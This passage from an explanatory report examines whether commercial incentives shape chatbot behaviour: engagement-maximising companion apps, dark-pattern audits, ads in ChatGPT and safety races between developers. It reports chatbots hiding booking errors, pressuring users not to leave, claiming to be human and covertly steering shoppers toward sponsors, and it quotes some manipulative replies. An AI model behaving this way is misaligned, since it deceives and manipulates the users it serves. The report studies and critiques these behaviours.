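El and Zou's results may apply more directly to businesses that adapt models for their own use. One of their training runs took an hour or two on a single high-end chip, so an online shop could afford a similar one. A frontier developer cannot prevent such training on an open model, but it can restrict training on its own service. OpenAI's service blocked El and Zou's election data but accepted their sales and social media data.

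### Keeping approval without losing accuracy

The most obvious remedy is to filter bad examples out of the training data. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking task the filter caught only the obvious lie, and training still rewarded the chatbot for hiding the error. The chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and began to talk users out of travelling, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather.

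Adding general safety examples worked less well. The harmful behaviour remained even when these examples made up as much as three quarters of the training data, while scores on standard safety tests improved. A company using this method could become more confident in a model that was still manipulating people.

Training aimed directly at honesty looks more promising. In the customer service experiments, it significantly reduced lying under a commercial incentive. The researchers could tell truth from falsehood because each case had a written policy and a customer record. Such training would suit refunds, bookings and product descriptions, where a company can check what the model says against its own files, but it is harder to apply to advice about a quarrel or a career.

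Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding accuracy while training a model for warmth, or training it on examples of kind but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. They have not tested either idea. GPT-5's lower sycophancy gives some reason for optimism, though many users found that model cold.

None of these methods directly addresses selective truth. To catch it, a grader would have to check what an answer leaves out and whether the model would have chosen the same facts for someone with the opposite view. Developers could test this by asking a model the same question twice, once as a user who doubts vaccines and once as a user who trusts them, and comparing the evidence in the two answers.

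## Are chatbots designed to keep people talking?

Training experiments show what a company could produce, but studying the products already on sale requires audits, in which researchers send a chatbot prepared messages and classify its replies. An audit can show that a chatbot discourages people from leaving, but rarely why. The model may have learned to be clingy from romantic fiction, it may have been instructed to act that way, or a clingy version may have done better in an A/B test. Showing that a company intended the behaviour takes evidence from inside the company.

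### How companion apps answer a goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before they close it, signalling that they are about to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, looked for farewells in 25,658 conversations from the early chatbot Cleverbot, the wellbeing app Flourish and a previous experiment. About 13% of the conversations contained one. The share was higher among longer conversations and exceeded half among some of the longest.

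The team then audited six popular companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a character and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers read the replies and marked as manipulative those that put emotional pressure on the user to stay. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that the chatbot would suffer, demanded an answer or hinted at something the user would miss. In 13% of the manipulative replies, the character behaved as if the user could not leave without its permission.

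| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye | Showed advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | No |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No |

Without Flourish, the average was 37.4%. The paper's abstract refers to 1,200 "real farewells", but a language model wrote the user's side, so only the apps' replies were real. The definition of manipulation is also broad enough to include "You're leaving already?", which a friend might say without meaning to manipulate anyone.

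On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random from those on the screen. Users write many of these characters, so a possessive vampire who grabs the user's arm may be following a fan's script. The companies are still responsible for choosing which characters to display, but that is a different kind of responsibility from instructing a model to cling to users.

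Advertising doesn't explain the ranking either. Of the five apps that manipulated users, the three that showed advertisements had the two highest rates and the lowest. Flourish shows that a companion app can let people leave politely. It is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and De Freitas and colleagues had predicted that it would behave differently. But one app with a different purpose and a different style of character isn't enough to show that the profit motive causes the others' behaviour. The researchers leave open whether the tactics come from training, developers' instructions or something else, and whether designers know how common they are.

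### Do these replies make people stay?

To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes to a companion chatbot called Jessie, which ran on GPT-4. Each participant then said goodbye and got either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative replies copied from the apps. They could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies, imagined that it came from an app they used, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

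| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time in the chat (seconds) | Extra messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Complains of getting no answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

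All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer. The paper's headline figure, an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, refers to the number of messages and starts from a very low base. For the teaser, the most effective reply, the increase was about three messages and 82 seconds.

People stayed because the teaser made them curious, and some because the more aggressive replies made them angry enough to answer back, rather than because they were enjoying themselves. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people kept writing. In three quarters of these, the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they were polite about it. One participant reassured the chatbot, "You have been more than enough". A company that counted messages would record all this as engagement, though much of it came from people trying to leave without being rude.

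A further experiment with 1,160 people found that the teaser worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so its effect doesn't depend on a long relationship. The teaser also left people's enjoyment unchanged.

The participants had not decided to leave, however; the researchers told them to say goodbye and that they could continue for as long as they liked. Someone who has to catch a bus might ignore the teaser. More importantly for a business, the researchers did not measure whether participants would have come back the next day. The quitting scores are the nearest evidence, and they suggest that clinging would lose an app customers. The teaser's score did not differ significantly from that of the neutral reply. A company choosing between these replies with an A/B test would probably drop the clinging and keep the teaser.

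### Hooks in general assistants

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini don't usually pressure people openly to keep talking, so audits of general assistants look for subtler behaviour. The best-known audit, *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), used 660 prompts written to provoke six *dark patterns*, design features that steer people against their own intentions. It tested 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the French company Mistral, and used three of these models to judge all the replies. On average, 48% of the replies contained the pattern the prompt was meant to provoke.

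One of the six patterns, called "user retention", had an average rate of 77%. A reply counts if the chatbot tries to foster a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what it is, so the rate does not measure how many users come back. It was 97% for Meta's Llama 3 70B, 84% for GPT-4o and 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sycophancy appeared in only 13% of the replies to prompts designed to provoke it.

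These rates apply when someone invites the behaviour, for example by asking the chatbot to be a friend, and would be lower in ordinary conversations. Kran and colleagues also tested the models without the private instructions that companies add to their chatbot products, and collected only one reply to each prompt. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

The abstract nevertheless concludes that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their makers' products, but replies alone can't establish that. The friendship results give some reason to doubt that the friendliness is deliberate. Mistral 7B, a small model that anyone can download and run, scored 93%, although a company earns nothing from the hours people spend with a model on their own computers. Some of the friendliness probably comes from the training text, or from general training in pleasant conversation. The differences between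 companies are more informative. Claude models had the lowest overall rates, between 30% and 36%, which suggests that developers can reduce this behaviour if they try.

Newer tests define the behaviour more closely. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) uses a language model to look for "engagement hooks", which it defines as uncalled-for tactics that prolong a conversation, encourage return visits or foster emotional dependency. Its examples include withholding available information, leaving a topic open for next time, and making the user feel guilty for having been away. The teaser phrases that OpenAI reduced in ChatGPT in March 2026 would count as hooks under this definition, so a leading assistant did use them. But the definition would also cover "Come back anytime", a common courtesy. A high score on such a test might therefore reflect manipulation or only good manners, depending on which hooks produced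 it.

Some evidence suggests that chatbots aren't always designed to keep people talking. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) compared how GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika respond to people in distress, and found that GPT-4.1 asked fewer and fewer follow-up questions over a four-week period. A model tuned to prolong conversations above all else would be unlikely to do this. The decline resembles what happened when Meta trained its chatbot on heart reactions. The researchers consider GPT-4.1's decline a fault, because a good question can help someone work through a problem instead of brooding on it. Auditors therefore can't assume that every question at the end of a reply is a trick to keep the user talking.

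### What heavy use goes with

If chatbots were designed to prolong use, the harm would depend on how heavy use affects people. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied these effects together in a survey and analysis of ChatGPT users and in a month-long trial.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey with 4,076 responses. Of these, 1,743 came from "power users", who on at least one day had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's advanced voice mode. The rest came from randomly selected users of the same mode. The two groups gave similar answers. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to be upset by changes to its voice or personality, but only a minority of either group saw it as a friend. People chose whether to answer the pop-up survey, so the results may not represent all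 users.

OpenAI also ran automated classifiers over the conversations of about 6,000 very heavy users, looking for signs such as affection or seeking support. Even in this group, emotional use was concentrated among a small number of people. Most of the signs were rare or absent in most users' conversations, but some users in the top tenth showed them in more than half of theirs.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,539 people for the trial reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 finished. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an "engaging" voice with a more expressive personality, and also to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

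Random assignment lets us estimate how each version affected use. People averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. The engaging voice got 11% more time than the neutral one. The gap between either voice and text was larger, perhaps partly because speaking takes longer than reading. People who could choose their own topics talked for longer than those with a set topic. The difference between the two voices is modest evidence that a warmer personality extends use. Dropout weakens this evidence, because the groups that finished may have differed in ways that the original groups did not.

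In the trial's most quoted result, participants who used ChatGPT more each day ended the month lonelier, socialised less and showed more emotional dependence and problematic use. The trial did not randomly assign how much people used ChatGPT, so something else could explain the result. The analysis allowed for how lonely people were at the start, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that lonely people talk to chatbots more. It can't rule out the effects of events during the month, such as a breakup in the second week that might make someone lonelier and also lead them to talk to ChatGPT more.

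Fang and colleagues found that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users when they compared people with the same amount of use. But being assigned voice or text changed how much people used ChatGPT, so this comparison is no longer between random groups. Talking for ten minutes a day is less typical of text users than of voice users, so the text and voice users who do it may be different kinds of people.

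Participants as a whole became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over the month. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change, and the researchers mention holidays and the season as other possible causes. Problems were mild on average, with emotional dependence at 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after a week.

Records of more extreme use fit the same pattern. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined users who had frequent and very long exchanges, some running to tens of thousands of messages within months. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, conversations went on for more than twice as long as after other messages. When the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience, they went on for more than 50% longer. Here too, the cause is unclear.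 Romance and claims of sentience may keep people talking, but people who are already absorbed may also draw such messages out of a chatbot.

Chatbots on companion apps still commonly claim to be human. In November 2026 the law scholar Andelka Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, asked several companion chatbots whether they were human. Characters on Character.AI, Nastia, Nomi and Kindroid said they were, while the assistant Pi said it was an AI. Some of the characters were playing a role, including one as Oscar Wilde, and few users would take that answer literally. The claim is harder to excuse from a Nastia character that called itself "fully flesh and blood".

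### What the lawsuits allege

Lawsuits could provide the missing evidence of intent, because courts can force companies to hand over internal documents. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states coordinated their suits, share the same lawyers and use long identical passages, so the eight complaints are closer to one argument than to eight independent investigations.

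The states' main allegation is that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful, especially to children. They also allege that OpenAI manipulates users to increase engagement and build dependency. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states cite the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence of this manipulation. But this behaviour doesn't establish OpenAI's purpose, because a badly weighted reward signal can produce flattery that nobody planned, as the GPT-4o update showed. The states also cite whistleblowers to support the separate claim that OpenAI knew about dangers and tested too little.

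The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against Character.AI and its two founders makes the engagement allegation more directly. Filed in January, it alleges that the company built its characters to attract children and cared more about engagement than about the children's wellbeing. It also alleges that the founders put rapid growth and future profits ahead of safety. The complaint relies partly on public interviews as evidence of the founders' state of mind. In one from January 2023, co-founder Noam Shazeer said the fun part was to "throw something out there and let people use it however they want". The remark suggests carelessness about how people would use the product rather than a detailed plan to hook them.

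Large parts of the complaint were blacked out until the state filed an unredacted version on 7 October. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) describes new passages, including transcripts from 2025 in which chatbots allegedly encouraged self-harm and a March 2025 email in which a user told the company's help centre about an abusive chatbot. If genuine, the email is evidence that the company received a warning. Neither the transcripts nor the email concerns decisions about engagement, and abusing users seems an unlikely way to keep them. Horwitz adds that the circumstances of the chats are unclear.

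Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to reproduce the alleged behaviour and could not. He ran his test after Character.AI had added safety measures, so it is weak evidence of how the chatbots behaved in 2025. The company did not immediately respond to his request for comment, but it has said that it prioritises users' safety. Google, which licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired its founders in 2024, denies any role in developing its products.

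The most direct internal evidence on engagement to have become public is OpenAI's "Code Orange" memo, which journalists revealed. Its reported target was for the number of daily users, not the length of conversations.

### What the companies say they want

In August 2025, before the states sued, OpenAI responded to the general charge in a statement on what it optimises ChatGPT for. It said that it does not aim to hold people's attention and that it cares less about time spent than about whether people have done what they came to do. Spending less time in ChatGPT, it said, is often a sign that the product worked. In the same statement, OpenAI introduced reminders that suggest a break during long sessions. It has described its goal as "healthy engagement".

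The statement also acknowledged that OpenAI looks at whether people return each day, week or month as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. That counts as engagement under the definition used here, so a target for daily users is compatible with the statement, even though many readers would have taken it as a promise not to pursue engagement at all. People return to products they depend on as well as products they find useful, and a count of returning users doesn't distinguish between the two. To identify "healthy" engagement, OpenAI would need a second measure, such as whether people are glad afterwards that they spent the time.

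Break reminders address long sessions, where the evidence of harm is strongest, but a user can dismiss one with a click. Their value depends on how many people stop because of them, which OpenAI could measure by withholding the reminder from a random group. In the goodbye experiment, a single sentence made people stay longer, so a well-written reminder might lead some people to leave sooner.

Bernard and Hendrix report that the states suing OpenAI dismiss several of its safety measures as a façade, including the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app.

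Character.AI has gone further for minors, announcing in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. The Kentucky Attorney General alleges, however, that children can get round the limit by entering a false birthdate. The company filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes a filing by 40 attorneys general who fear that a buyer could reverse these voluntary measures. A buyer would have a reason to do so, because the users are part of what it would be paying for.

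### Companions, assistants and agents

The case that chatbots are deliberately designed to keep people talking is strongest for companion apps, where the conversation is the product. Fang and colleagues cite an estimate that people spend about four times as long with companion chatbots as with professional ones such as ChatGPT. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a study of companion chatbots that resist when users try to leave, reports that some apps limit how much dialogue users get, and interprets this as a step towards charging for interaction. An app that sells extra messages, unlike one with a flat subscription, earns more when users keep talking. The study proposes the term *relationship-based deceptive patterns* for designs that exploit people's impulse to look after a relationship. The polite farewells to Jessie suggest that this impulse is strong even towards a chatbot people met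 15 minutes earlier.

Makers of general assistants have less reason than makers of companion apps to prolong a conversation, and more reason to make their product a daily habit. Some of their customers want a quick answer, and a programmer who has to sit through teasers may switch to a rival. The audits found the most blatant pressure to stay in companion apps. That fits the difference in incentives but doesn't prove it, because nobody has given the same goodbye test to companions and general assistants. The two categories also overlap, since people use ChatGPT for company and OpenAI adjusts its warmth to suit them.

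Personal agents such as Meta's Muse, or the Dots that OpenAI began rolling out in October 2026, could keep users without much conversation. Someone might give an agent a few instructions in the morning and leave it to work, so time in the app would be a poor measure of how much they relied on it. An agent that can act unprompted can also send notifications while the app is closed, as often as its maker chooses. Switching agents is harder than giving up a chatbot and its old conversations, because the user may have to reconnect email, calendar and payments and teach the new agent their preferences. Neither the goodbye audit nor DarkBench would detect this kind of dependence. An audit of agents would have to count unrequested notifications and test how easily a user can move to a competitor.

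## Does advertising change what an assistant says?

The worry that advertising corrupts answers predates chatbots. In 1998 Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, wrote in their paper on its design that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". In their example, a search for mobile phones returned a study of how phones distract drivers as its top result. A search engine paid by phone sellers would struggle to justify that result to them. Two years later Google began selling advertisements, which it labelled and kept separate from the ordinary results. OpenAI now promises the same separation in ChatGPT.

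### From a test to $1 billion a year

Altman had once called advertising a "last resort", according to the marketing news site Storyboard18. On 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would try advertising and published five principles in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). Two of them bear directly on design: advertisements "do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you", and OpenAI does "not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT".

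OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February with logged-in American adults on the Free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the company announced pilots for Canada, Australia and New Zealand in March and had launched ads in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea by August. On 31 August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put the ad business at an annualised $1 billion, with tens of thousands of advertisers in over 40 countries. A few days earlier, advertising agencies had complained on LinkedIn that they saw no results from the ads, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026).

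Holiday shopping inflated advertising revenue in early December to an annualised $3 billion, about 6% of OpenAI's revenue. That is roughly $2.50 a year for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, many of whom see no advertisements.

Other companies have different policies on advertisements. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) lists their official positions as of May. Google may place advertisements above or below AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, and in some markets inside them. Microsoft keeps advertisements separate from the response, and Anthropic allows none in conversations with Claude.

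### How OpenAI chooses an advertisement

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) summarises a technical account that OpenAI gave in October, which describes a process with roughly five steps.

1. Software turns the conversation into search queries and numerical representations of its meaning, and looks for advertisements that match.
2. A language model trained for the purpose reads the chat and nominates candidates.
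3. Other checks remove candidates that are ineligible, irrelevant, unlikely to interest the user or over budget.
4. An auction settles placement and price.
5. The advertisement appears below ChatGPT's reply, with a neutral introduction written by yet another model. The system drops it if it seems inappropriate or arrives too late.

Advertisers supply a maximum bid and "context hints", which describe the conversations where their product might be relevant. OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* recommends starting at $3–5 a click and describes the auction as "relevance-weighted" and "second-price". OpenAI has not published the formula, but auctions of this type usually multiply each bid by a relevance score. Suppose the café owner asks about espresso machines. A manufacturer bids $4 with a relevance of 0.5, and a leasing firm bids $3 with a relevance of 0.8. The leasing firm wins by 2.4 to 2.0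 and pays $2.50 (2.0/0.8), the lowest bid that would have matched the manufacturer's score. The manufacturer could have won by bidding more than $4.80.

None of these steps involves the model that writes the answer. OpenAI runs the advertising services, models and code separately, so a fault in them doesn't delay the reply. An outsider's analysis of ChatGPT's browser traffic, described by the small technology site AI Beat (2026), found that advertisements travel in the same data stream as the answer but as separate objects. That fits OpenAI's description, though browser traffic can't show what influenced the text.

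### Will a model favour a sponsor if asked?

In laboratory tests, advertising changes what most models say. Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a majority of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight costing about twice as much as the alternative. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiment on ten open models and two older OpenAI ones. They told each model it was a booking assistant for a site with three airline sponsors. A user wanted to fly to Mumbai, and the model could offer a sponsored flight at $1,200–1,500 or an unsponsored one on a similar schedule at $500–700.

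The open models recommended the sponsored flight in 47% of trials on average, ranging from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. GPT-4o did so in 45%. When the user had already asked to book the cheaper flight, GPT-4o still brought up the sponsored one 79% of the time, and in 71% of those cases it did not clearly disclose the sponsorship.

The researchers found that both OpenAI models, when instructed to promote payday lenders, did so in all 200 replies to users in financial distress. But they counted any reply containing a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", so a warning against payday loans would count as promotion. They read 30 replies at random and concluded that such errors were below 2%, but 30 replies are too few to support that figure.

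The bias nearly disappeared when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. The rate of sponsored flight recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the open models and from 53% to zero for the OpenAI models. The models could evidently compare the flights fairly, but customers would need to know to ask for the table.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined whether people follow such recommendations and whether they notice. In the study, 2,012 American e-book readers chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

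| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

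Accuracy here means the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually promoted. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. Only 22.3% of participants who used the openly persuasive chatbot noticed any bias, and 14.6% of those who used the secretive one did.

Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference on its own. The large effect came from what the model said, which rarely had to be false. Invented claims were only three percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books. The tactics most closely associated with success were adding caveats to the other books and describing them without enthusiasm. This is a commercial use of selective truth, which can mislead even a careful reasoner.

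Salvi and colleagues conclude that labels may not protect people. Their data are consistent with labels reducing persuasion by anywhere from zero to about 12 points, so labels may help somewhat. The stakes were also low, since most participants took a dollar when offered one instead of their book. Those whom the chatbot had persuaded kept their books about as often as the others, so there is little sign that persuasion left them with a worse choice. Sponsors were picked at random, so a promoted book was on average as good as any other, whereas the expensive flight was plainly a worse deal.

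Including ads may also make an assistant's answers slightly worse in general. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that instructing a model to include ads lowered its scores by about 2% on some benchmarks.

In all these experiments, the model that advised the user had instructions from the seller. OpenAI says that its answering model has none, so the results describe ChatGPT only if OpenAI breaks that promise. They apply more directly to shops and travel sites that build their own assistants. They may also apply to future advertising formats. In its January announcement, OpenAI suggested that users might soon be able to ask an advertisement questions before buying, and in August it promised "more native" ways for businesses to reach people. Digiday's *OpenAI looks beyond a single ad format* reports that OpenAI's job listings include conversational advertisements among the formats. A chatbot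 that answers questions for an advertiser would resemble the persuasive bookseller, even if ChatGPT's own answer above it remained impartial.

### Longer chats, or more shopping?

In *Claude is a space to think*, Anthropic argues that advertising changes a company's incentives even when ads stay out of an assistant's answers. It warns of "an incentive to optimize for engagement" and points out that the most useful conversation may be a short one.

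Advertising may give a company more reason to get people talking about things they might buy than to keep them talking for longer. In most ChatGPT campaigns, advertisers now pay for clicks or aim for outcomes such as sales. To take invented figures, suppose that one answer in ten carries an advertisement, 1% of advertisements get a click and each click brings in $3. The average answer then earns 0.3 cents. If it costs one cent to compute, a longer chat only loses more money. But if half the answers in a conversation about tents carry advertisements and 3% of those get a click, each answer earns an average of 4.5 cents, which more than covers the computing cost.

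A model could move conversations in that direction without recommending any sponsor, for instance by ending advice on a camping trip with an offer to compare tents. OpenAI's promise about time spent would not cover this or daily visits. Its promise that answers depend only on what helps the user should cover both, if OpenAI applies it to follow-up questions as well as recommendations.

No published evidence shows that advertising has lengthened ChatGPT conversations or made them more commercial. In March, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that users dismissed few advertisements, but it gave no figures and did not define the metrics. Neither measure would detect a shift in conversations towards shopping. OpenAI could look for one by comparing conversations in countries that got advertisements early with conversations in countries that got them later.

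### Personal disclosures

OpenAI describes how its advertising uses personal information, so this is the one effect that doesn't need an experiment to establish. The system matches advertisements to the topic of the conversation and, if personalisation is on, to past chats, memories and earlier reactions to advertisements. Users can switch personalisation off and delete the data. OpenAI does not show advertisements to people it believes are under 18, and its launch rules kept them away from topics such as health, mental health and politics.

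Advertisers don't see chats, and OpenAI says it gives them only totals such as views and clicks. In *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (2026), Battelle, a journalist who has written a history of Google, skeptically paraphrased the policy as a promise not to sell people's data but to "lease it in aggregate and target you personally". He expected the simple first ad format to become far more sophisticated, as Google's and Facebook's had.

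By August, OpenAI had added custom audiences and a "Pixel", software on an advertiser's website that reports back what visitors do there. Clicks can also give advertisers information that OpenAI never shares with them. For example, an advertiser could write an advertisement for people selling a house during a divorce and give its link a distinct tracking code. Anyone who arrives through that link has probably been discussing a divorce. The inference is uncertain, because context hints guide the matching but don't determine it, and OpenAI says it has safeguards against narrow targeting. The risks would be larger if advertisers could bid on individual queries, which *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) warns might give them access to sensitive messages.

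The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights notes in *OpenAI's New Business Model* that keeping ads away from sensitive topics is harder than it seems. An ordinary commercial question about refinancing a mortgage becomes sensitive when the user mentions that she can't sleep for worry.

### Who pays for free access?

OpenAI defends advertising on the grounds that it lets more people use better models without paying. Free users can refuse advertisements if they accept fewer messages a day. Someone who can't afford a subscription may reasonably accept a labelled link under an answer rather than a weaker model or a lower message limit.

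So far, investors pay for far more of that access than advertisers do. At December's rate, advertising would bring in $750 million a quarter, while OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter was about $10.9 billion. The argument therefore depends on advertising revenue growing, and Anthropic distrusts that growth. It concedes that opt-in advertising might avoid some of the problems, but argues that advertising incentives tend to expand once a company has them.

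Anthropic has its own interests in refusing ads. It sells largely to businesses, so it gives up less by refusing them, and it advertised the refusal in a Super Bowl commercial, described in PPC Land's *Anthropic drops millions on Super Bowl ad savaging OpenAI's ChatGPT ad pivot*. Its promise also protects only people who use Claude directly. In the bookshop experiment, Claude followed the seller's instructions, and the researchers found no significant difference in persuasiveness between the five models.

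### What outsiders could check

Outsiders can see where advertisements appear and whether they are labelled. They can also study who gets them, as Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) did in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*. Whether advertising changes the answers is harder to verify. The NYU Stern Center argues that users cannot audit this without access to OpenAI's training data and methods.

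Outsiders could detect some of advertising's effects on an assistant's answers, even if they could not see how those effects arose. In one test, an advertiser would switch its campaign on and off in randomly chosen weeks while researchers put the same shopping questions to ChatGPT. This would be better than comparing free accounts with paid ones, because a bias that entered in training could affect both. If ChatGPT normally recommends the brand in 20% of answers, about 6,500 answers with the campaign on and 6,500 with it off, which software could collect in days, would give researchers a good chance of detecting a rise to 22%.

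This test would miss slower influences. For example, OpenAI could compare two versions of its answering model on live users and keep the one that brings in more advertising revenue, without ever showing the model an advertisement. Nobody has reported that OpenAI does this, and its principles seem to forbid it, but only its internal records could show whether it does.

So far, the evidence that sponsorship biases recommendations comes from models that researchers instructed to favour a sponsor. The public record shows that ChatGPT displays targeted advertisements below its answers, but not whether advertising biases the answers themselves.

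## Why would a company release a system sooner than it thinks wise?

A company might want another month to test a new model but release it today because it expects a rival to launch next week. If every company reasons this way, all of them test less than they would like. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if all the companies held back, but each has a reason not to.

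### A game with two companies

Suppose two companies are preparing similar models, and each can either test fully or rush. The table shows what one company earns, in invented units of profit. The other faces the same choices and payoffs.

| | Rival tests fully | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests fully | 8 | 3 |
| Company rushes | 10 | 5 |

If the rival tests fully, a company that rushes earns 10 instead of 8, because it has the market to itself for a while. If the rival rushes, it earns 5 instead of 3 by rushing too. Each company therefore earns more by rushing whatever the other does, so both rush and earn 5, when they could each have earned 8 by testing fully. Promising each other to test fully doesn't solve the problem, since each company would earn 2 more by breaking its promise.

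If a rushed release brings a penalty of 4, perhaps through a fine, a lawsuit or lost customers, rushing earns 6 when the rival tests and 1 when the rival rushes. Testing still earns 8 or 3, so both companies test and neither pays the penalty. Any penalty above 2 would have the same effect. Because the penalty leaves both companies better off, a company can sincerely ask for a rule that it would not follow alone.

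Repeated releases can also discourage rushing. Suppose each company tests fully until the other rushes, and from then on rushes every time. Rushing first earns an extra 2 once but costs 3 in every later round. If there is always a probability δ of another round, the expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), and rushing doesn't pay if

3δ/(1 − δ) > 2

which means δ > 40%. But this only works if each company can find out whether the other rushed, and outsiders rarely know how thoroughly a company tested.

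The payoffs in the table cover only the companies' own earnings. Harm to other people counts only if the companies have to pay for it, so two companies that both test "fully" may still test less than would be best for society. The table also leaves out what users gain from getting a better model sooner.

### Trading safety for speed

A company can also cut its testing a little. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams try to build the first very powerful AI and each decides how much safety to give up.

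Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, and each team picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, capability mostly decides the race, so teams gain little by cutting safety.

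In the simplest version, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cost is an extra risk of disaster, also ε, but this matters only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

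"Racing to the Precipice" models n teams competing to build AI first. A team that skimps on safety is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. In the model, µ is how much skill affects who wins, relative to skimping on safety, and e is how much each team dislikes a rival winning, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster). If no team knows its own or its rivals' skill, every team takes full precautions when µ is at least en. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). Adding teams raises that chance because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer a disaster through its own carelessness.

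Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know their own capability, or everyone's. With µ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

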